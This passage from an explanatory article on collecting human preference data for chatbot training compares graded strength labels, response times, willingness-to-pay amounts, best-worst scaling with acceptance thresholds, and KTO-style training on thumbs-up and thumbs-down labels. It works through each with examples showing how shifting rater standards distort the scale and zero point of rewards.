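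The data may not determine the scale of the scores. Suppose a pair has a lead of 2.0, and its label "much better" begins at a cutpoint of 1.5. The model gives that label a probability of σ(0.5), or 62%. Doubling every score and cutpoint raises this to σ(1), or 73%. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every pair's lead already falls in the interval for its label, doubling everything always lowers the loss. There is then no best solution, so they add a penalty on large cutpoints. This keeps the scores stable, but the size of a "unit" in the finished reward model then depends partly on how strong a penalty the developer chose. The labels still give some information about relative sizes, such as whether one gap is larger than another.

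### When "much better" comes to mean more

In the running example, response C has a quality of 2.5 and A has 0.5, so C leads by 2.0. Take a scale with four labels and no option for a tie, and suppose "much better" begins at a difference of 1.5. If raters later want a difference of 2.5 before they use those words, the formula predicts these labels:

| Label | Cutpoint 1.5 | Cutpoint 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
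| C is much better | 62% | 38% |
| C is slightly better | 26% | 50% |
| A is slightly better | 9% | 11% |
| A is much better | 3% | 1% |
| Total preferring C | 88% | 88% |

This is a stretch, which changes the reported strength of a preference but not its direction. A shift changes neither, so if raters' acceptance threshold rises from 1.0 to 2.0, C still leads A by 2.0 and every figure in the table stays the same.

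A developer who trained on labels from both periods with a single set of cutpoints would get compromise cutpoints, perhaps with "much better" at 2.0. Suppose two pairs both have a true lead of 2.0, but one was judged only in the first period and the other only in the second. The "much better" label alone would make the first pair's lead appear to be 2.5 and the second's 1.5.

How often C wins can be used to detect this. If C's lead over A had really shrunk to 1.0, with the cutpoint still at 1.5, 38% of raters would call C much better, the same share as after the stretch. But only 73% would prefer C at all, instead of 88%. Repeated judgments of a stored pair can therefore distinguish a smaller lead from a stretch.

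Over 14 weekly batches of annotation for Llama 2, annotators chose "significantly better" less often and "negligibly better" much more often. Meta's researchers attributed this to their improving models, whose responses were harder to tell apart. That may well be right, but annotators who had grown harder to impress would have produced the same trend, and the strength labels alone can't rule that out.

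Afsharrad and colleagues' tests of noisy labels don't show how a stretch would affect their method either. For "systematic shift noise", they moved labels one step up or down, and RewardBench scores stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, against 84.3% with clean labels. But they chose each label's direction by coin flip, so the errors largely canceled out, whereas raters whose standards move together would all make the same error.

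Strength labels also don't locate the zero point, since two unacceptable responses can differ as much as two good ones. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of the pairs, both were safe in 47%, and in the remaining 18% the annotators preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Meta had to ask about safety separately to learn this. When its researchers also trained the safety reward model on those answers, the share of unsafe responses it caught at a fixed cutoff rose from 73% to 90%. Its accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, so judging it by comparisons alone would have hidden most of the improvement.

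### Inferring strength from other signals

The time a rater takes to choose can indicate how strong the preference is, because people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. Annotation software can record this time without any extra work from the rater.

Psychologists explain the link with the *drift-diffusion model*. While a person considers two options, evidence accumulates as a random walk with a steady drift toward the better one, and the person chooses when it reaches one of two boundaries. The drift equals the difference in value, so a large difference usually leads to a quick choice. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that without the response times, this model reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) gives each labeler a separate drift and uses the times to estimate the average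 preference of people who disagree.

Response time is a fairly weak signal when the differences are moderate. In the simplest form of the model, the average time to choose between two responses that differ in quality by d is proportional to tanh(d/2) / (d/2). Choosing between C and A, which differ by 2.0, should take only 24% less time than choosing between two equal responses, and choosing between B and A, which differ by 1.0, should take only 8% less. An extended version of the model adds the time people need to take in the options. With two long chatbot answers, reading could easily account for most of the recorded time.

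Some people also read faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) never compares a fast reader's times with a slow reader's. It sorts comparisons into groups, such as one per annotator, and ranks those in each group from the strongest apparent preference to the weakest. It assumes only that within a group, a stronger signal goes with a stronger preference. The signal can be noisy, and the method doesn't require converting seconds into strength of preference.

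The reward model then learns to reproduce these rankings. A comparison's lead is the winner's score minus the loser's. The probability that a comparison ranks first is proportional to e raised to its lead, and each later place is filled the same way from the comparisons that remain. A dummy entry with a lead of zero always ranks last, so training pushes every winner's score above its loser's.

Suppose one annotator preferred C to A quickly and B to A slowly. If C leads A by 2.0 and B leads A by 1.0, the probability that C–A ranks first is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 67%. B–A then ranks ahead of the dummy entry with probability σ(1), or 73%. A group with only one comparison gives ordinary Bradley–Terry training, so developers can mix in data that has no strength signal.

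In simulations where each group worked at a different speed, the method needed 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry training to reach the same accuracy. Pooling everyone into one group lost most of that advantage. Response time performed poorly in the test on real annotators, which used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged pairs of chatbot responses, with four annotations for each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the recorded times were too long to be informative because annotators also had to rate particular qualities and write justifications.

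Stated strength ("slight" or "clear"), ranked within each annotator, did little better. It added a statistically insignificant 0.6 points to the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. Agreement among the four annotators did help, adding 3.0 points. But measuring agreement requires several people's judgments of the same pair, which most datasets don't have, and it has the same spelling-mistake problem as soft labels.

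Ranking within groups could still protect strength labels from a moving standard if each group came from one labeling session. Kaufmann and colleagues mention sessions as one possible way to form groups, but they didn't test whether this protects the labels. If an annotator wants a larger gap in March than in January before saying "clear", the pairs called clear in March should still have larger gaps than the pairs called slight in March, so the ranking within March should still be correct. Response times would benefit in the same way if an annotator speeds up with practice. However, the method can't use real differences between sessions, such as a month in which one model pulled far ahead.

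### A price on the difference

Whitfill and Slocum argue that alignment needs *cardinal* feedback, meaning numbers that can be added and traded off against each other. In their proof that better-or-worse choices aren't enough, two candidate models differ on only two prompts, and each model is better on one of them. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Since they would give identical answers to every comparison, any training method that relies only on comparisons must choose the same model for both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

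Words such as "slightly" and "significantly" don't fully solve this, because nobody knows how many slight improvements outweigh a significant one. With money, an improvement worth $5 is worth five improvements of $1. Whitfill and Slocum therefore used *willingness to pay*, which economists have long used to measure how much people value things. Labelers chose the better response and entered the largest amount they would happily spend to get it instead of the other. The reward model then learns scores whose difference matches the amount, by minimizing

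loss = (lead − w)²

where w is the amount. In theory, with enough such data and a labeler who values money as the proof assumes, this always finds the preferred model.

Five labelers supplied more than 25,000 of these judgments, which Whitfill and Slocum published as *CardinalPrefs*. The labelers reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse response to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In an example with a low value (0.13), both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly, and one was a little more formal and informative.

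To test whether the amounts lead to better decisions, Whitfill and Slocum needed to know which *model* people preferred, so they used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which let labelers consider all the differences at once. They then compared two versions of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The version trained on amounts favored the labeler's preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and the version trained on plain choices did so in 83%. The two versions disagreed in 48 cases, and the one trained on amounts favored the preferred model in 92% of those. The impossibility result therefore identifies a real problem, but plain choices were usually enough in this small setting.

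In full-scale training on CardinalPrefs, using amounts instead of choices changed which pairs the model got right but barely changed how many. On held-out pairs, both versions favored the preferred response about half the time (51.6% with amounts, 51.1% with choices). Weighting the pairs by willingness to pay raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. The version trained on amounts did better where the responses differed in substance, but much worse where they differed in style (55.6% against 66.7%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that measures wins against GPT-4, it won 5.9% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the version trained on choices. Both models were weak by that measure, so it's hard to know whether a strong model would benefit as much.

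A dollar is a steadier unit than "much better" in that its meaning doesn't depend on how many labels the form offers. But a dollar is worth less to someone who has more of them, so a well-off labeler might offer $10 for an improvement that a student would price at $1, even if both care about it equally. If developers added up the raw amounts, the richer labeler's preferences would count for ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum's proof also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a labeler at any level of spending, which is reasonable for cents but less so for large sums.

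They deal with differences between labelers by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of that person's amounts. This removes the effect of wealth if wealth multiplies everything a person offers by the same factor. It also removes any real difference in how much people care, and the resulting unit is no longer a dollar but depends on which pairs the labeler saw. Suppose a labeler's amounts have a standard deviation of $2 while the models are uneven, and $0.50 a year later, when most responses are similar in quality. If the developer rescales each year separately, a $1 improvement counts as 0.5 in the first year and 2 in the second, even though the labeler values it the same. Rescaling the whole record at once avoids this, but then a labeler who becomes less generous for any other reason will appear to see smaller improvements.

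The amounts in CardinalPrefs were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between real and hypothetical offers, but that research wasn't about chatbot answers. The dataset also combines values in money with values on a relative scale, where the labeler gave a reference improvement the value 1 and judged everything else against it. Only one labeler judged each training pair, and agreement between labelers was about 67% on a small separate set.

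None of these experiments asked the same people to price the same improvement months apart, so they don't show whether the amounts people offer stay stable when their rating scale stretches. The amounts might not, because someone who has become used to getting good answers for free may offer less for a given improvement than they once would have.

Measuring the difference in money doesn't set a zero point either. Whitfill and Slocum prove that preferences between models determine the scores only up to a choice of unit and a separate constant for each prompt, the same c(x) that Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined. A labeler who would pay $5 to replace a dangerous answer with a less dangerous one gives the same label as one who would pay $5 to replace a good answer with an excellent one.

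## Can best-worst choices be given a zero point?

In *best-worst scaling*, raters see a small set of items, usually four, and name the best and the worst. Jordan Louviere developed the method around 1990, and market researchers, who call it MaxDiff, use it to learn which product features or flavors people care about most. Raters don't choose between words like "slightly" and "much", so the format has no category boundaries that a stretch could move.

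Choosing the best and worst of four responses settles five of the six possible pairs. If a rater names D best and A worst among A, B, C and D, then D beats the other three, and B and C both beat A. Only the order of B and C remains unknown.

The usual way to turn these choices into scores is to count:

score = (times named best − times named worst) / times shown

If a response appears in eight sets, and raters name it best in four and worst in one, it scores (4 − 1) / 8, or 0.375. Scores run from −1 to 1.

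To connect the score to latent quality, suppose D has a quality of 3.5 and joins A, B and C from the earlier example. Raters choose the best response with probability proportional to e raised to its quality, and the worst with probability proportional to e raised to *minus* its quality. (This treats the two choices as independent, which can't be quite right, since nobody names one response both best and worst.) Of 100 raters, the rule predicts:

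| Response | Quality | Named best | Named worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 64 | −0.61 |
| B | 1.5 | 9 | 24 | −0.15 |
| C | 2.5 | 24 | 9 | 0.15 |
| D | 3.5 | 64 | 3 | 0.61 |

### Is it more reliable than rating?

In the best-known test, *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, workers saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. This second version used 6,414 sets of four, with each term in eight sets and ten workers per set, so both versions had the same total number of annotations. Comparing every pair of terms once would have taken more than five million judgments.

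Nobody knows the true positivity of a phrase, so they measured whether the results were reproducible. They split the annotations randomly in half, scored the terms from each half, and correlated the two rankings. The average correlation was .98 for best-worst scaling and .95 for the rating scale. Best-worst scaling needed only 30% as many annotations as the rating scale to reach .95.

Its advantage was largest when terms had about five annotations or fewer, which is common in practice, and when they were hard to judge. The figures were .98 and .96 for single words, .91 and .78 for phrases with a negation, and .79 and .17 for the 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong".

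The experiment counted one judgment of four terms as equal to one rating of a single term, and Kiritchenko and Mohammad didn't measure which took more effort. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, cite an estimate that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. At that ratio, collecting 30% as many best-worst judgments as ratings would take 35% more time. The ratio comes from a different task, but the problem is probably worse for chatbot answers, since a rater has to read four of them before choosing.

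Kiritchenko and Mohammad also had workers rate 180 terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, and the changes averaged 1.27 points. Changes were more common after longer gaps. But the workers didn't repeat any best-worst sets, so the experiment doesn't show how much steadier those choices would have been.

Later results are more mixed. Han and colleagues built a ranking method that uses best-worst choices to sort items repeatedly into top, middle and bottom groups. It ranked product reviews well, but every extra round of sorting meant judging the whole collection again. A simple slider gave similar rankings with less work, and Han and colleagues recommend the slider for large collections.

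*How reproducible is best-worst scaling for human evaluation?* (van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues, 2023) failed to reproduce the results of a study comparing basketball reports written by four computer systems and by people. The system that filled in templates came last for grammar, coherence and avoiding repetition in the original study, but first on all three in the reproduction. Raters in both studies saw only two reports at a time, so naming the best and worst was just a pairwise comparison. The new raters also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, and van Miltenburg and colleagues believe that both studies were too small. The failure is therefore weak evidence about sets of four, though it does show that asking for choices instead of ratings doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The paper also cites two studies of dialogue systems in which *magnitude estimation*,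 where raters express quality as a ratio between numbers, was more reliable than best-worst scaling.

### A good response in strong company

Best-worst choices can be used to train reward models, and *From Perception to Punchline* (2025) describes a project that did this with human rankings of memes. But like pairwise comparisons, the choices depend only on differences in quality. If A, B, C and D all became worse by 3.0, D would still score 0.61, although its quality would be only 0.5.

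In the counting formula, each judgment adds one "best" and one "worst", which cancel out across the set. If every response appears equally often, the average score is always zero, whether the responses are excellent or terrible.

A response's score also depends on what raters see alongside it. C scores 0.15 in the table, but it would score 0.61 next to three weaker responses (qualities −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) and −0.61 next to three stronger ones (3.5, 4.5 and 5.5). Researchers reduce this problem by mixing items at random, so that each one appears with a cross-section of the collection. The scores are then relative to the whole collection, so scores from two separate collections still can't be compared.

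Bagdon, Karmalker and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *You are an expert annotator*, when they used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, in place of human raters. On tweets that people had scored for emotion with best-worst scaling, the model's best-worst scores correlated at .78 with the human scores, compared with .66 for its best rating-scale results. On 1,250 news headlines that people had rated from 0 to 100, the rating scale did slightly better in the version closest to the original study (.73 against .69).

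Bagdon and colleagues suggest that the shape of the scores explains the reversal. People had rated most headlines low for emotion, and GPT-3.5's ratings were mostly low too, but its best-worst scores formed a bell curve around the middle. Someone who saw only those scores wouldn't know that most of the headlines expressed little emotion. A newer, better model would have the same problem, because counting best and worst choices discards the absolute level of emotion.

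Researchers often convert the scores to a more familiar range. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) uses 0 to 1, and *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 to 7. A 4 on the 1-to-7 scale means only that the item was in the middle of its collection, even though the converted scores look like ratings.

Vennemeyer and colleagues studied when chatbots flatter their users. Annotators judged 718 sets of four sentences, choosing the strongest and weakest praise in each. These choices ranked the sentences by intensity but couldn't show whether any of the praise was excessive. To judge that, two of the researchers separately labeled 1,000 responses as containing warranted or excessive praise. Their labels agreed well (0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two experienced schoolteachers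 who labeled responses without special training agreed less well with the researchers, at 0.45 on average. A separate yes-or-no question can supply the zero point that best-worst choices lack, but its position depends on who answers.

### Two ways to add a threshold

Market researchers have the same problem. Lattery (2010), in *Anchoring Maximum Difference Scaling Against a Threshold*, imagines two customers who would rank a list of product features in the same order, though one considers all of them important and the other doesn't care about any. They would give identical best-worst answers.

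Louviere's solution was *dual response*. After each set of four items, raters say whether all of them are important, none are, or only some are. For AI outputs, the question could be about acceptability instead. The alternative is the *direct binary* method, in which raters judge items individually after finishing all the best-worst sets. The survey can cover every item or only a selection, often as a checklist.

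Both methods add an imaginary *threshold item* to the data, with a quality equal to the rater's acceptance threshold, r. The answers then become comparisons with it:

| Answer | Comparisons added |
|---|---|
| None of the four is acceptable | The threshold item beats all four |
| All four are acceptable | All four beat the threshold item |
| Some are acceptable | The best response beats the threshold item, which beats the worst |
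| B is acceptable (direct question) | B beats the threshold item |
| B is not acceptable (direct question) | The threshold item beats B |

A direct question therefore follows the earlier approval formula. A "none" answer follows the same rule as Arena's "both are bad" votes, with four responses instead of two. Analysts usually set r to zero, so that acceptable items have positive scores and unacceptable ones negative.

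Orme (2009), in *Anchored Scaling in MaxDiff Using Dual Response*, tested whether a dual-response question puts separate collections on one scale. One group of people judged 24 features of fast-food drive-throughs. Orme then gave the 12 most important features to some new participants and the 12 least important to others. Ordinary best-worst scores couldn't have shown which 12 were more important. With the dual-response question, all 12 of the more important features scored above all the others, and the combined scores explained about 95% of the variation in the first group's scores. The extra question took people about three seconds per set.

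### Why "some" says so little

Most dual-response answers are "some". In Lattery's survey, which showed four features at a time, "some" made up 72% of the answers. A majority would be expected from simple probability. If half the items in a collection are acceptable, a random set of four has a 1-in-16 chance of being entirely acceptable and the same chance of being entirely unacceptable, which leaves 87.5% of sets mixed.

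An answer of "all" or "none" places all four items on the same side of the threshold. "Some" places only the best and the worst, leaving the middle two undetermined. If an item is in the middle every time it appears and the answer is always "some", it is never placed relative to the threshold.

A shift in standards can also go unnoticed. At a threshold of 1.0, responses B, C and D are acceptable, but at 2.0 only C and D are. A perfectly consistent rater would answer "some" both times, although their answer to a direct question about B would change from yes to no. Real raters aren't perfectly consistent, so a shift would still produce fewer "all" answers and more "none" answers, but those answers are rarer.

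Analysts still have to include the "some" answers. An early version of the method ignored them, and Lattery found that it gave the wrong pattern of positive and negative scores for 113 of 163 respondents. For example, it put every feature above the threshold for people who had answered only "all" or "some". Adding the comparisons in the table corrected the pattern for all but one respondent.

The direct method avoids undetermined items and is quicker. Lattery's respondents took about 19 seconds to complete a checklist of all 20 features, compared with 4.3 seconds for each of up to 15 dual-response questions. But they applied a stricter standard on the checklist, which showed ten features at a time. In almost a fifth of judgments, a feature counted as "very important" in dual response but not on the checklist, while the reverse happened in only 4% to 5%.

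Lattery also gave some people only 12 of the 20 features, which changed the checklist results more than the dual-response results. People seem to have judged each feature partly against the others on the screen, much as listeners did in the speech tests. Showing one output per screen might reduce the effect, though raters would still remember the outputs they had just seen.

### What happens when the answer costs money

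Saying that something is acceptable usually has no consequences for the rater. Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, tested whether people answer differently when it does. In a preregistered experiment, 448 people judged 16 PlayStation 5 games, each shown with its price. From each of 16 sets of four, they picked the games they were most and least likely to buy. Half also answered dual-response questions about which games they would actually buy, and the other half answered direct questions about this.

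The experimenters also varied whether these answers had consequences. Every participant had a 1-in-40 chance of winning a €55 prize. In the incentive groups, the survey answers could determine how the prize was split between a game and cash, so overstating interest in a game could cost participants money. In the other groups, the survey answers were hypothetical. Everyone then made the same further choices, which had real consequences and included an option to buy nothing. Schramm and Lichters tried to predict these choices from the survey.

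| | Direct, real incentives | Dual response, real incentives | Direct, hypothetical | Dual response, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices predicted correctly | 64% | 66% | 46% | 50% |
| Predicted a purchase, but the person bought nothing | 10% | 10% | 22% | 22% |

Incentives made a large difference, but the type of threshold question did not significantly affect either figure. Without incentives, people overstated what they would buy. The opposite error, predicting no purchase when the person did buy something, was uncommon in all four groups.

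Incentives had a smaller effect on the order of the games. In a separate task, participants ranked six games. Their rankings correlated with the predicted ones at about .64 on average in both hypothetical groups, and at .65 and .72 in the incentive groups. This suggests that the incentives mainly moved the threshold, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two effects.

The two methods also put the threshold in different places, though they predicted choices about equally well. With real incentives, "buy nothing" ranked above all 16 games in average choice probability under dual response, but fifth under the direct method. About 70% of dual-response participants contradicted themselves at least once, for example by implying that a game was worth buying in one set but not in another.

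Buying a game is a more concrete decision than calling a chatbot's answer acceptable, so these effects may not be the same size for chatbot ratings. But if the threshold is this sensitive even when people see a price, there is little reason to expect raters to hold it steady when their judgment involves no price and has no consequences.

### Keeping the two kinds of answer apart

In anchored best-worst scaling, a shift in raters' standards moves the zero point but not the ranking. When the acceptance threshold rises from 1.0 to 2.0, raters choose D as best and A as worst just as often as before. But if the analyst uses the threshold as the zero point in both periods, the scores of all four responses fall by 1.0, as if the model had become worse.

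Orme warned that thresholds may also differ between respondents, so adding the threshold question gives up some of the protection that best-worst choices offer against differences in how people use a scale.

Developers can keep that protection by storing the best-worst choices separately from the threshold answers, along with the date, the exact wording and the other outputs on the screen. They can use the choices to estimate differences in quality, and the threshold answers to estimate the minimum quality raters accepted in each period. If they save only a combined score, they can't tell whether a drop came from worse outputs or stricter raters.

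This works only if the choices connect the periods. If raters judge January's outputs only against each other, and June's only against each other, the threshold answers are the only link between the two months. Including some of January's outputs in June's sets adds a link that a shift in the threshold can't distort, although a change in the raters' criteria still could.

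## What does a single "desirable" or "undesirable" label record?

A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer shows whether the answer met that user's threshold for acceptance. Unary feedback therefore supplies the zero point directly, without the extra question that best-worst scaling needs.

A single label gives much less information about how far a response is from the threshold. With a threshold of 1.0, responses B (quality 1.5) and D (quality 3.5) will both get more approval than disapproval, and a thumbs-up for either looks the same in the data. Differences in quality can be measured only from the share of raters who approve, because they match differences in the log-odds of approval. Far from the threshold, even this takes too many labels to be practical. Responses with qualities of 6 and 7 would have approval rates of 99.3% and 99.8%, and telling them apart would take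 about 2,000 labels of each. Responses in a live chat are nearly all unique, so most get one label or none.

Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked such models whether a response was good, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as its score. For most judges, these scores picked the better of two responses at least as well as ratings from 1 to 10 did. But the scores bunched near 0 and 1, so they matched graded ratings from people and GPT-4 less closely.

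### How KTO learns from one label at a time

The best-known way to train a chatbot on such labels is Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose *prospect theory* describes how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and losses weigh about 2.25 times as much as equal gains for the median person in Kahneman and Tversky's experiments.

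KTO needs no separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original chatbot, π_ref, and trains another copy, π_θ. For a prompt x and an output y, the *implied reward* is

R = log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

R is zero at the start, when the two copies are identical, and rises as training makes the output more likely.

The method then needs a reference point, z0. In theory, z0 is the average R over outputs from the current trained model. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has diverged from the original. Generating new outputs is slow, so KTO estimates z0 from a small batch of training examples. It pairs each prompt with an output from a different prompt, averages R over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

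The label determines which of two formulas gives the output's value, v:

desirable: v = λ_D · σ(β(R − z0))

undesirable: v = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − R))

The loss is λ_D − v for a desirable output and λ_U − v for an undesirable one. The constant β controls how quickly the value v levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U let the developer compensate when one label is rarer. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable labels between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. With one desirable example for every ten undesirable ones, λ_U would be 1 and λ_D between 10 and 15. Despite the method's name, this favors gains over losses. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding bad answers matters more, they suggest giving undesirable labels more total weight.

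Suppose the original model gave response B a log-probability of −40 and the partly trained model gives it −35, so R is 5. The mismatched pairs average 2, so z0 is 2. If β is 0.1 and both weights are 1, then β(R − z0) is 0.3.

| | B is labeled desirable | B is labeled undesirable |
|---|---|---|
| Value | σ(0.3) = 0.574 | σ(−0.3) = 0.426 |
| Loss | 0.426 | 0.574 |
| Slope of the loss as B's log-probability rises | −0.0244 | +0.0244 |

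Training lowers the loss. If it could adjust the log-probability directly, with a step size of 10, the desirable label would raise the log-probability from −35 to −34.76 and lower the loss to 0.420, while the undesirable label would reduce the log-probability to −35.24. Real training adjusts the network's weights, which also changes the probabilities of other outputs. Making all outputs in the batch more likely, including the mismatched ones, would change the loss little, because z0 would rise along with R.

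The slope is greatest when R equals z0 and shrinks on either side. If R exceeded z0 by 50, a label would have about a thirty-seventh of the effect it has in this example. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this partly protects against wrong labels, since a "desirable" output to which the model assigns a very low probability may be mislabeled. They acknowledge that the model may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

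### Where the labels came from

In the original experiments comparing KTO with direct preference optimization (DPO), most of the labels came from split preference pairs. The preferred response became "desirable" and the other became "undesirable", an assumption that Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves call naive. Raters had not judged whether either response was acceptable, so these labels had no real zero point.

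Using labels of this kind, KTO performed at least as well as DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one human evaluation on 214 prompts, people preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for the DPO model's answer.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also broke up the pairs to test whether KTO depended on them. Keeping only one response per prompt removed 72% of the training data from the OpenAssistant dataset. KTO won 63.1% of its comparisons with the dataset's answers, against 60.0% for DPO with full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. In another test, KTO outperformed DPO with 90% of its desirable examples removed. KTO therefore doesn't need both responses from a pair. But the remaining labels still came from comparisons, so these tests don't show how well KTO works when raters judge each response against a threshold.

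*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) came closer to real unary feedback. It counted a helpfulness score of 5 as a thumbs-up and anything lower as a thumbs-down. The researchers chose that cutoff, and if they had chosen 4 instead, every response with a score of 4 would have been a thumbs-up.

Jung and colleagues' method, BCO, replaces KTO's loss with the ordinary loss for a yes-or-no classifier, which is −log σ(R − δ) for a thumbs-up and −log σ(δ − R) for a thumbs-down. R is the response's reward, and the reference point δ is midway between the average rewards of the two groups. They proved that on paired data this loss is always larger than DPO's, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on DPO's loss. They also found that KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement on Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of preference pairs, so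 KTO's early parity with DPO doesn't hold everywhere. The two teams also disagree about using a logarithm in the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues added one to KTO, its score on grade-school math problems fell by 11 points, but they kept KTO's reference point instead of using BCO's.

*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) changed the reference point again. It adapted KTO to models that refine a whole text in parallel, for which the usual estimate of z0 would take too much computation, and used the average reward of the batch instead. The trained model beat the original in 62% to 66% of comparisons.

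A weakness of the batch average is that it shifts toward the rewards of the more common label. Suppose desirable outputs have an average reward of 4 and undesirable ones −2. The midpoint is 1, but in a batch that is 90% undesirable, the average is −1.4. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* because they used one person's writing as the positive examples and the far more plentiful writing of other people as the negative ones. They keep a separate running average for each label and use the midpoint of the two.

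In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) found that models trained on their own fresh outputs had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as models trained on stored ones, with both KTO and DPO. They closed the gap by regularly replacing the frozen copy with a recent version of the trained model and limiting the influence of words whose probability had changed a lot. This worked only if the original model was already fairly likely to write the stored outputs.

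### The model's reference point and the rater's

All these reference points come from the probabilities that the model assigns to outputs. None of the methods estimates the rater's threshold, r.

Ethayarajh and colleagues present z0 as a stand-in for human expectations. They assume that people judge an output against everything the model might have written, and note that people would give too much weight to outputs they had recently judged. But the calculation of z0 uses no information about how strict the raters were. At the first training step, R and z0 are zero for every output, whether the raters were lenient or harsh. After that, z0 changes as the model changes. If raters suddenly became stricter, they would label more outputs "undesirable", and z0 would not adjust to compensate.

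BCO's δ has the same limitation. It is the midpoint between the average rewards of outputs labeled desirable and outputs labeled undesirable, which isn't the quality at which raters start to approve.

### Pooling labels from two periods

Suppose equal numbers of raters label A, B and C when the threshold is 1.0, and again after it has risen to 2.0. If a share p of a response's labels are desirable and both weights are 1, its average KTO loss is

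p − (2p − 1) · σ(β(R − z0))

The response's probability affects the loss only through the second term, so 2p − 1 gives the labels' net effect on that probability. When 2p − 1 is positive, training makes the response more likely.

| Response | Threshold 1.0 | Threshold 2.0 | Both periods pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.24 | −0.64 | −0.44 |
| B | +0.24 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| C | +0.64 | +0.24 | +0.44 |

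Most raters in the first period call B desirable, and most in the second call it undesirable. When the two periods are pooled, these labels cancel exactly. B's average loss is then 0.5 whatever probability the model gives it, so the model learns nothing about B, even from thousands of labels. The three responses keep their order, but the zero point is now at 1.5, which was not the raters' standard in either period.

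The number of labels from each period also matters. If the first period supplied three times as many as the second, 56% of B's labels would be desirable and training would favor B. If the proportions were reversed, training would suppress it. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when labels for a prompt's two outputs conflict, the best solution under KTO's default weights is to produce the majority's choice every time, which they consider a strength when data is noisy. Here, though, the conflict comes from a shift in raters' standards rather than from noise, so the majority depends on when the developer collected the most feedback.

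KTO therefore also makes little use of the unit in approval rates. In theory, its loss keeps falling as C becomes more likely and A less likely, no matter how narrow the majorities are. A classifier loss like BCO's, with equal weights, is lowest when σ(R − δ) equals the share of desirable labels. The pooled labels would then put C above B by 0.94, close to the true difference of 1.0. The logarithm in this loss preserves more information about distance, but the zero point is still a blend of two standards.

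The conflict is harder to see in real logs, because raters in different periods usually judge different outputs. A weaker answer from a lenient period can have the same approval rate as a better one from a strict period, and KTO then favors them equally. This could happen on a site like Chatbot Arena, where the models improved while voters became harsher.

### When the learner's skill moves the threshold

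Raters may sometimes shift their standards deliberately, because people who are teaching often praise improvement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. After every step, the worker set a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats), with zero meaning "do nothing".

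The experimenters had scripted the dog's behavior. In the third and last round, every dog took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest. Only the first two rounds differed between groups. The table gives the feedback on the first step of the last round.

| Dog's earlier behavior | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (walked through the green) | +9.8 | +24 |
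| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good (took the best route) | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step tended to earn a reward from people who had seen the dog do worse, and a punishment from the others. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback reflects an *advantage*:

advantage = value of this action − average value of what the learner currently does

For chatbots, this would mean that the acceptance threshold moves with the model's current performance. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example with three possible actions, A, B and C, ordered from worst to best. While the learner nearly always chooses A, B has an advantage of +1.0 and earns praise. Once the learner nearly always chooses C, B has an advantage of −1.0 and earns punishment, even though the trainer has been consistent and hasn't changed their mind about B.

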